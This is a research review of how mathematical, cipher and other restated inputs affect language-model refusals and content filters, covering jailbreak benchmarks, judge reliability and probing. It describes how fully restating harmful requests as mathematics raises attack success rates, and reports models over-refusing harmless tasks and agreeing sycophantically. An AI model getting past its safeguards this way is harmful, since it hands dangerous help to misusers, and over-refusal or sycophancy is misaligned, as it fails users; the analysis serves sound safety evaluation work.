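# Symbolic, mathematical and figurative inputs and the content filters of language models: what the studies show

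## How models and filters read a request

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous collection of writing to reply to text with text. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and many also run separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. People have looked for ways around these measures, usually called jailbreaks, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. One family of jailbreaks uses restated inputs, which keep the meaning of a request but change its form, by writing it as a mathematics problem, in a substitute alphabet or as a poem. To find out whether the safety measures work as well on restated inputs, researchers compare the results with the plain-language baseline, which is the result for the same requests in ordinary words.

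### The layers that can stop a request

The first obstacle to a harmful request is the model itself. After pretraining, in which the model learns from a general collection of text, the developer trains it further on demonstrations and on human ratings of its replies, so that refusal becomes the more likely response to some requests. Refusal is a learned behaviour rather than a list of banned topics, and it is produced by the same network that does algebra and writes sonnets.

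The other obstacles are guards, which are separate classifiers outside the model that read a prompt, a reply or both and decide whether to block. An input guard checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output guard checks the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI says a monitor in its image generator checks all the text and images going in and then checks the finished picture. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call refusal training a model-level defence and guards system-level defences. Researchers who test a downloaded model on their own machines usually face only refusal training, while customers of a commercial service may face both, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

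A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. When the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to the company's announcement as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Developers combine these layers because each misses something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and suggests using them alongside a safety-trained model and further monitoring ("defence-in-depth"). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives similar advice because indirect phrasing can often get past text filters. It also recommends monitoring the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe,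 a small classifier trained to test whether the activations carry some piece of information.

### What abstraction does to a request

Two trains leave stations 300 kilometres apart at the same moment and travel towards each other, one at 70 kilometres an hour and the other at 80. When do they meet? Let *t* be the number of hours until they do. Then

70*t* + 80*t* = 300, so *t* = 2.

Put back into words, the trains meet after two hours, 140 kilometres from the first train's station.

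The equation from the train problem also describes two pumps filling a 300-litre tank at 70 and 80 litres an hour, and a reader who had only the equation could not tell which problem it came from. The surrounding words define what *t* and the numbers stand for. A restated input that keeps its meaning has to carry that information in some form. A model that recovers the meaning well enough to act on it has decoded the input, but a filter that depends on telltale words has much less to go on.

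Language models are fairly good at this kind of translation, often better than at the calculation that follows. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on school word problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, scoring how well the models wrote the expression separately from how well they calculated the answer. Without written intermediate steps, the models failed mostly at the calculation. When the four larger models were allowed to write out their steps, their accuracy at calculation rose by 58.7 percentage points on average, while their accuracy at expressing a problem in letters rose by only 6.7 points.

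The same researchers then looked inside one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The model settled on the operation (add or subtract, say) several layers before it computed the result. When the researchers copied the internal state from a problem that called for *x* − *y* into a five-plus-three problem, the answer changed from 8 to 2. So the model held something like the abstract structure of a problem, in a form that worked for both letters and numbers. These were very simple sums, and the study was not about safety. Still, if a model can carry the structure of a problem from letters to numbers so easily, it is a bit puzzling that refusal does not carry over too.

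### Three questions inside one score

Cheng and colleagues object that a single final score for word problems combines two skills. Safety tests have a worse version of this problem, because one score can combine three questions: whether the model decoded the input, whether its safety behaviour responded, and whether the answer was useful. A model that gives no harmful answer to a restated request may have refused it or failed to understand it, and a model that does answer may give a worthless answer.

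Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, with the last label covering cases where the model had not understood the prompt. They did not score quality, and reported only anecdotally that the answers often looked informative and accurate. HarmBench leaves quality out because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure safety separately from ability. Under its rules, a clear attempt at a harmful task counts as a success even if, for instance, the code in it is wrong. That seems right for comparing refusals, but it makes the score a poor estimate of actual harm. To estimate harm, researchers need graded scoring of the answers.

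Researchers can use harmless text to measure decoding on its own. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to recover encoded passages, some harmless and some harmful. On the four easier encodings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71% of the harmless passages exactly and 46% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o recovered 48% and 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro could decode almost nothing of either kind, so the lack of a gap in its results is not evidence about its safety.

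Maskey and colleagues treat models' lower accuracy in recovering harmful text as over-refusal, since a model can recover a sentence without carrying it out. Some of the shortfall probably has another cause. On one encoding, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but a looser measure of overlap with the original fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which looks more like small copying errors than refusals.

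### Two explanations for the gap

Early studies used ciphers to find the gap. Many current models resist most of the older methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though new methods keep appearing. The explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 have held up better than the particular attacks.

They called one of them mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms for which its safety training never included an example of refusal. As evidence, they compared two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow certain unusual inputs and so did no harm with them, while the more capable GPT-4 could follow them and sometimes complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a related pattern, in which chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in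 languages that are rare in the training data.

Their other explanation is competing objectives, which can arise even when the input is familiar. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these aims conflict, for instance through a harmless-looking demand about wording that an ordinary refusal would break. One such demand led GPT-4 to answer 22% of a set of 32 harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the demanded wording with something neutral, the figure fell to 6%, so the content of the demand accounted for at least part of the effect.

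This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because the models were proprietary. But the explanations point to different repairs. If the problem is competing objectives, the fault lies in what the training rewards, and a larger model will have the same fault. If the problem is mismatched generalisation, broader safety training should help, and making a model more capable without it could make the problem worse. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the rise in refusals on its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, from 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

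Wei and colleagues also argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise a filter may be unable to read an input that the model reads easily.

In practice the two explanations are hard to distinguish. A restated input usually comes with an instruction to solve, continue or interpret something. The reply would look the same whether the model failed to connect the input with the requests it learned to refuse, or made the connection and followed the instruction anyway.

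### Counting failures in both directions

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answered instead of refusing, according to a judge. The judge is the person or model that labels the replies. Here is an invented example, with the same 100 harmful requests in two forms:

| Form | Answered | Refused | Not understood | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
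| Plain words | 4 | 96 | 0 | 4% |
| Restated | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30% |

Restating the requests raises the attack success rate by 26 percentage points over the plain-language baseline. The model decoded 80 of the 100 restated requests and answered 30 of those 80, or 37.5%. If a later version decoded all 100 and refused the same proportion, its attack success rate would rise to 37.5% even though its safety behaviour had not changed.

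Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model or filter refuses or blocks harmless requests. If the same model refuses 7 of 100 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 7%. A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible, but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so both figures are needed to judge a guard.

A model that refuses more harmless requests is not always well protected against attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested two open models on 100 harmless requests about sensitive topics. Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%. Llama-2 withstood three of the four attack methods tested almost completely, but the fourth succeeded on 90% of the harmful requests.

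Results also depend on which layer the tester measures. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. The system had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. All three results can be true, since they cover different requests and the first describes the model's own replies.

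### Test sets and judges

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are two standard test sets. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 use only text and 110 involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked on every model and no model that withstood every attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family. They also fixed the length of the replies because they had found that length alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours, but it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, so researchers can test over-refusal and attack success on matching material.

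Results depend on which judge decides whether a reply is harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. A judge that matched strings of text agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time. The best judge, a Llama-3-70B model with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. It wrongly marked 11.6% of the acceptable replies as harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

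Errors of that size can distort a comparison, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how. Write α for the true attack success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

At the Llama-3-70B judge's error rates, the true rates of 4% and 30% in the invented example would be measured as about 15% and 36%. The gap would shrink from 26 points to less than 22, assuming the judge errs equally often on both forms, which it may not. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately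 for each model and each attack method. This is especially good advice for restated inputs, since a reply in symbols or verse may also be harder for the judge to read.

The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one earlier collection of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid.

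The number of attempts also affects the success rate. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, 392 attempts (the number in one study they re-examined) have a 98% chance of drawing at least one. They sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A restated request tried 50 times would therefore have a higher success rate than a plain request tried once, even if the restating had no effect.

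## Requests restated as mathematics

In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) reported that 13 models gave harmful answers to an average of 73.6% of requests restated as mathematics, compared with about 1% of the same requests in plain words. The increase could have come from the mathematical notation or from the rewriting, which removes most of the original words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*.

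### Notation without restatement

Zhang and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench and the 100 from JailbreakBench and changed them in six ways. Three used full restatement, in which another language model rewrote the whole request as a mathematical problem. In the other three, a fixed rule added notation and left the text mostly unchanged. A single automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, labelled every reply as harmful or as a refusal.

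Requests fully restated as mathematics had an average attack success rate of 46% on HarmBench and 56% on JailbreakBench. Requests with added mathematical notation had average rates of 11% and 9%, hardly more than the 10% and 7% for requests in plain language.

These averages cover different sets of models, though. The researchers tried full restatement on eight models and added notation on only four of them. The other four include GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which gave far fewer harmful answers, and Vicuna 13B, which is probably weak at mathematics. A fairer comparison uses only the four shared models. Here are their HarmBench results, with each group averaged over its three versions:

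| Model | Plain words | Notation added | Fully restated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 1.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Average | 8.0% | 11.0% | 56.2% |

Three versions on four models make twelve results in each group, so the averages come from

fully restated: 674.8 ÷ 12 = 56.2%

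notation added: 132.2 ÷ 12 = 11.0%

plain words: 32.1 ÷ 4 = 8.0%.

The gap between restatement and notation is therefore about 45 percentage points, compared with 35 in the published averages. For JailbreakBench, the same calculation gives 64% for restatement, 9% for notation and 6% for plain words.

The average for notation is low, but results varied. One version raised the share of HarmBench requests that GPT-4o mini answered from 12.6% to 30.2%. Claude answered at most 3.1% of requests with added notation, a smaller share than it answered in plain words. Perhaps its safety training had covered thinly disguised requests, so the disguise made a refusal more likely.

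The researchers also tested whether repeating the text within each prompt changed the results. The average change across 56 comparisons was about half a point, and the change was five points or less in 48 of them.

### Lighter changes in other studies

Studies of other light changes also find small average effects. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in plain English and in four other forms, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. The rate of harmful answers showed a statistically significant rise in only one of the 20 comparisons with plain English, from 7.6% to 13.5% when GPT-4o mini received the requests in Chinese. It showed a significant fall in five.

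Light rewording can still lead a model to reply unsafely. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe reply in plain English but an unsafe one in at least one other form. The averages barely changed because different requests drew unsafe replies in different forms. Full restatement as mathematics raised GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe replies by 44 percentage points, compared with at most 6 for light rewording. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences would need to have a large effect to explain the gap.

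In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in eight open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three categories of attack that altered the surface of a request drew unsafe replies 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 11% for plain requests. Attacks that gave the model a role to play or a structured format to work in drew them 33% to 36% of the time. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, keeps the list of attacks secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved mathematics. Maple and colleagues also warn that a low rate may only mean that the models failed to decode the request.

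### Is the rewriting responsible?

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to safety measures that, they argue, mostly match patterns in ordinary language. A rule that only adds notation leaves the original words there to match, but once a request is fully restated as mathematics, a reader has to work through the problem to find the harmful meaning. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

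The results for Vicuna fit this account, since a model that cannot follow the mathematical problem cannot extract any content from it, harmful or otherwise. Vicuna had the highest plain-language baseline on HarmBench, at 22.0%, but its rate under one of the three restatements was only 21.4%.

However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restated prompts also differed from the others in length, complexity and formatting, and that they cannot attribute the whole gap to the rewriting. The two groups of prompts also came with different instructions, which they do not list among their limits. This could matter quite a lot, given how much a single demand about wording mattered in Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-4. Some of the 45-point gap may therefore come from competing objectives.

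A better-controlled experiment would send the plain requests with the same instructions as the restated ones, padded with harmless text to the same length. If the success rate stayed near 8%, the rewriting would be the obvious cause of the 45-point difference. The rewriting probably matters, because notation alone had so little effect, but nobody knows how much of the difference it explains.

In 2024, Bethany and colleagues used a small language model to turn each request and its mathematical restatement into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.27, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They concluded that restating a request greatly changes how a model represents it.

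This is weak support for the explanation. The vectors came from a model that was not among those tested. A harmless word problem about two trains would presumably also be far from its equation, so the distance may reflect the difference between prose and mathematics and have little to do with refusal. Low similarity could even mean that the rewording lost some of the original meaning. Zhou and colleagues guarded against that by having their judge rate whether each reworded request kept its intent. This check is especially useful when a model does the rewriting, because the model may soften the request.

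### Newer models

The eight models in the 2026 study include older and newer ones from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the plain-language baseline and the range over the three full restatements:

| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, restated | JailbreakBench, plain | JailbreakBench, restated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 50–60% | 10% | 53–70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9% | 15–31% | 6% | 25–57% |
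| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 13–32% | 5% | 25–52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 50–65% | 4% | 63–78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 59–67% | 11% | 61–70% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o mini on HarmBench. The improvement on JailbreakBench was smaller, and one restatement still succeeded there on 52% of the requests. On HarmBench, the three restatements succeeded against GPT-5 on an average of 24% of requests, about ten times the rate for plain-language requests.

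An input filter in OpenAI's service could account for part of GPT-5's advantage, but it probably explains little of the improvement. The filter blocked some prompts about biology and weapons before GPT-5 received them. Zhang and colleagues mention no such filter for GPT-5 mini, which averaged 23%.

Google's newer model showed no clear improvement over its older one. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 62% on HarmBench against 59% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 67% against 70% on JailbreakBench. It also answered more of the requests that were not restated as mathematics, so the problem was not confined to mathematical prompts.

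Zhang and colleagues also suggest that one of their restatements works better than another against newer models, because its success rate on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini averaged 42%, compared with 37% for the other. This seems premature, since on GPT-5 alone the first restatement did better on HarmBench (32% compared with 28%) but worse on JailbreakBench (48% compared with 52%). With 100 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

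The GPT-5 results also include some chance variation. The researchers ran each prompt once, and the GPT-5 models did not accept the setting that makes replies more repeatable. This may not matter much for older models. Zhou and colleagues used that setting to send each plain request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the replies often changed, but no request that had received a safe reply then received an unsafe one.

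Maple and colleagues found that the larger models they tested, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. The three smaller models gave more, by about 21 percentage points on average. The larger models may have recognised the attacks or failed to decode them, or the judge may have failed to read the replies. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

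### One judge and two labels

No human checked the labels in the 2026 study. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the fact that a yes-or-no label does not show whether an answer would be useful.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three scoring procedures to the same eight attacks. One attack, which translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

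Something similar could happen with mathematics if a model solved the abstract problem and added nothing harmful. The effect should be smaller in the 2026 study because its definition of success required substantive harmful content. But without a human check, it is hard to know how well the judge, GPT-5 nano, applied that definition.

It is unclear whether errors by the judge would make the averages of 46% and 56% too high or too low. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three small general-purpose models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful replies. GPT-5 nano is also a general-purpose model, though presumably a more capable one. If it makes the same kind of mistake, the averages are too low.

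In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and concluded that automated judges often inflate attack success rates and are, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance. Their sample was hard to judge because it contained only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful.

In a human-labelled sample, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, an attack that never drew an unsafe reply would still score 37.9%, but every category of attack in the benchmark scored lower. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark than on the sample, so the sample's error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results.

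For the same reason, the fall from 73.6% in 2024 to 46% and 56% in 2026 is poor evidence that models have become safer. Bethany and colleagues judged replies with HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with human judgments on 87 of 100 replies. In Gao's tests, that classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct. This would reduce 73.6% to about 61%, if the share were the same for the 2024 replies.

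Both studies tested GPT-4o mini. It scored 77.5% in the 2024 study. When Zhang and colleagues reused that study's way of restating requests, it scored 60% on HarmBench and 70% on JailbreakBench. The model was nominally the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the requests, the model that restated them or the judge.

Comparisons between model generations have this problem too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge that followed fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. In the 2026 study of mathematics, the judge came from the same family as the two best-performing models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. This overlap may not have affected the results, but using a judge from another company would have removed the doubt.

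OpenAI also changed what it trains its models to do. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely can, which sometimes means giving a partial answer that nobody could act on. GPT-5 nano had only two labels for such an answer, harmful or refusal, and neither quite fits.

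## A controlled test of whether safety carries over with ability

Most studies of mathematical restatement could not distinguish a model's refusal of a request from a failure to understand it. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, addressed this by testing ability and safety in the same unfamiliar form. They rewrote exam questions and harmful requests using a simple, reversible rule that changed the characters. Then they checked whether a model that could answer the rewritten exam questions would still refuse the rewritten harmful requests.

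### Four quantities

Each model gets four scores. Task utility is the percentage of exam questions that the model answers correctly, and alignment failure is its attack success rate on harmful requests. The letter *o* marks the original inputs and *t* the transformed ones, which are the restated inputs:

| | Plain inputs | Restated inputs |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Task utility | *U*ₒ | *U*ₜ |
| Alignment failure | *A*ₒ | *A*ₜ |

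Li and colleagues change only the form of the input and compare the two resulting differences, *U*ₜ − *U*ₒ and *A*ₜ − *A*ₒ, to see which is larger. They compare differences because it makes little sense to compare a percentage of correct sums directly with a percentage of harmful answers.

The researchers measured utility with three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They took the harmful requests from AdvBench. They used 100 items from each source and converted restated replies back into English before scoring them. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both gave it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

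The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini show why both kinds of score are needed. Before the researchers adapted it to the restated form, it gave no harmful answers to restated requests, but it also scored 0% on all three restated exams. *A*ₜ alone would make the model look perfectly safe, even though it could not handle these inputs at all. A high *A*ₜ is also ambiguous, because it does not show whether the model's other abilities broke down along with its refusals.

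### Results after adaptation

The researchers adapted some models to the restated form by further training, known as fine-tuning, and others only by putting examples in the prompt. Here are the fine-tuned models, with utility averaged over the three exams:

| Model | Utility, plain | Utility, restated | Failure, plain | Failure, restated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before adaptation | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
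| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.2% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 51.9% | 57.9% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.7% | 49.4% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.3% | 50.6% | 80.3% | 78.0% |

After adaptation, GPT-4.1 mini on average did about as well on restated exams as on plain ones, though it scored 9.7 points lower on MMLU and 5 points higher on arithmetic. Its alignment failure was 61 points higher on restated requests than on plain ones. Li and colleagues call this pattern alignment–utility asymmetry.

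Two of the open models, Mistral and Qwen, fit the pattern poorly. Mistral answered about 80% of the harmful requests in plain language, which left little room for restating them to raise that rate. Qwen's arithmetic score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%. Two larger models, Llama3-70B and Gemma-4-31B, fit the pattern well. Their exam scores changed by at most four points, while the failure rate rose from 2% to 63% for Llama3-70B and from 11% to 67% for Gemma-4-31B.

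Adaptation lowered GPT-4.1 mini's plain MMLU score from 79.3% to 62.7% and raised its plain failure rate from zero to 13.3%. It also lowered Llama3-8B's average on the plain exams from about 71% to 52%. "Utility kept" therefore means kept relative to a model that adaptation had already weakened.

An exam question has one right answer, whereas most harmful requests ask for open-ended writing, which models may simply handle better when a request is restated. To test this, the researchers rewrote the harmful requests with harmless aims, such as an article on how to protect endangered species. Four fine-tuned models followed the restated versions nearly as well as the plain ones, with drops of 0.7 to 4.4 points. Even Qwen lost only 1.6 points. Restating the matching harmful requests raised the failure rate by 51 to 64 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with exams and strengthens the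 case for the asymmetry.

The effects were smaller in commercial models that learned the form from examples in the prompt, without retraining. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed on 2.3% of plain requests and 43.0% of restated ones, and no exam score changed by more than 7.3 points. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 0% and 12%, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant answered only 1% of the restated requests and refused most of the rest in ordinary English.

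Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 refused without returning any text, which Li and colleagues attribute to changes in Anthropic's filtering. If the harmless questions were also refused this way, the result reflects over-refusal as well as protection. Filters may also explain some of the other low failure rates among the commercial models.

### Harmful examples in the training data

One objection to these figures is that the models may have answered restated harmful requests because the researchers had taught them to. Some of the examples used for adaptation were harmful requests with answers.

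Li and colleagues therefore adapted Llama3-8B again with no harmful examples. It averaged about 60% on the exams in both forms. It answered 1.7% of the harmful requests when they were in plain words and 40.3% when they were restated. The effect does not require harmful examples, but they enlarge it. Failure on restated requests was 67.7% in the main run and reached 79.7% with the largest share of harmful examples tried.

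A breakdown of the replies from one run helps to interpret the 40.3%. With no harmful examples, the model answered 41% of the restated requests, refused 10% and gave unclear replies to the other 49%. Four in five of the clear replies were therefore harmful answers. In the main run, which included harmful examples, the figures were 71%, 3% and 26%, so the extra harmful answers mostly replaced unclear replies rather than refusals. The harmful examples may have improved the model's coherence in the new form more than they increased its willingness to give harmful answers.

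The commercial models gave mixed results when their prompts contained only harmless examples. Gemini's failure rate on restated requests fell from 43% to 11%, so most of its failures seem to have depended on the harmful examples. Claude's rose from 12% to 28%, perhaps because harmful examples in a prompt are a cue for Claude to refuse.

### Does harmless training wear refusal away?

Removing the harmful examples still leaves fine-tuning itself as a possible cause, because fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. Both models became substantially more likely to fulfil unsafe requests with either dataset.

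Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a larger study of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. After light fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests written in plain English, up from 0.7%.

Li and colleagues reply, correctly, that their adaptation cannot have eroded safety in general, because it left refusal of plain requests almost intact, at 1.7% failure. But it may have eroded refusal only for requests in the form used in training. Their 40.3% failure rate for restated requests falls within the range that Cao and colleagues found for plain requests after harmless training in plain English. The models, requests and judges differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it is hard to tell from the fine-tuned models whether refusal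 failed to carry over to the new form or whether the training eroded it there.

Nobody changed the commercial models' weights, so Claude's rise from 0% to 28% with harmless examples cannot come from a loss of safety training. However, a long run of answered examples might still encourage a model to answer the next request.

Another experiment tested whether adding examples of refusals to Llama3-8B's training would reduce failures on restated requests. When the refused requests were in plain English, the failure rate fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. When the same requests were in restated form, it fell to 8.3%, with little effect on the exam scores. This result fits mismatched generalisation, but it also fits local erosion, which refusals in restated form would repair too.

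The tests of utility and safety also differed in that the fine-tuned models wrote out each exam question in plain English before answering it, but did not do so for harmful requests. When the researchers dropped this step from the exams, the results for harmful requests hardly changed. When they required it for both, the models refused far more of the restated harmful requests. Llama3-8B's failure rate on these fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and Gemma-7B's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to its 17.7% on plain requests.

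### When the model can no longer decode

If the failures depend on the model's understanding the request, they should disappear when it no longer can. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B by corrupting a growing share of the restated text. They deleted characters, replaced them or inserted extra ones. The table compares arithmetic scores with failure for deletion and insertion:

| Share corrupted | Deletion: arithmetic | Deletion: failure | Insertion: arithmetic | Insertion: failure |
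|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

With deletion, the model's ability and its rate of harmful answers fell almost together, and replacement gave a similar result. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the content of the requests when it gave harmful answers, because a broken model producing harmful text at random would not have become safer as its input became harder to read.

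Insertion was the exception, because at the highest level the model could answer almost none of the exam questions but still gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests. The researchers read the replies at the 30% level to rule out a mistake by the judges. They found that 44% of the replies to harmful requests were at least partly on topic, close to the 45% failure rate the judges reported. The model also responded at least partly to 40% of the matching harmless requests, even though its exam scores were near zero.

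So the model still understood the restated text. Inserted characters leave the original ones in place and in order, and a model can write an article from the gist of a request, whereas solving an arithmetic problem requires every number and every relation between them. *U*ₜ can therefore be misleading, because a model that scores near zero on exams may still be able to decode a request. Someone who relied on exam scores would have wrongly concluded that insertion made the model harmless.

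### Sycophancy and bias

Li and colleagues tested models for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user instead of giving the better-supported answer) and reliance on stereotypes, as well as refusal.

| Model | Sycophancy, plain | Sycophancy, restated | Stereotyped answers, plain | Stereotyped answers, restated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 68.7% | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% | 70.3% | 7.3% | 28.7% |

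One question in the bias test mentions a janitor and a professor and asks which did better at school. The text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that it cannot be determined. Choosing the professor counts as a stereotyped answer.

All four rates rose, and Li and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is not limited to refusal. The evidence on bias is weaker than it looks, because guessing could also raise the rate of stereotyped answers. A model that missed part of the question and picked one of the three answers at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time, more often than either model did. The published measure counts only stereotyped choices, and a count of answers that went against the stereotype would show how much of the rise came from guessing.

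Guessing is less likely to explain the sycophancy results, because a model choosing at random between two positions would agree with the user about half the time, and both models' agreement rates moved further above half.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model may answer a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, or despite detecting it. To find out which, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations of the adapted Llama3-8B, using only plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. They then applied the same probes to restated requests.

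A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On plain requests, the probes scored about 99% in layers 16 to 20 of the network. On restated requests, they scored about 50% in layers 0 to 7 and about 80% in layers 16 to 20. Li and colleagues conclude that harmfulness appears later and less distinctly in restated inputs. The published scores support "less distinctly" better than "later" because they include none for plain requests in the early layers.

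The 80% is also a minimum. A probe trained on plain text detects harmfulness only when the model represents it as it does for plain text, so a probe trained on restated requests might detect more.

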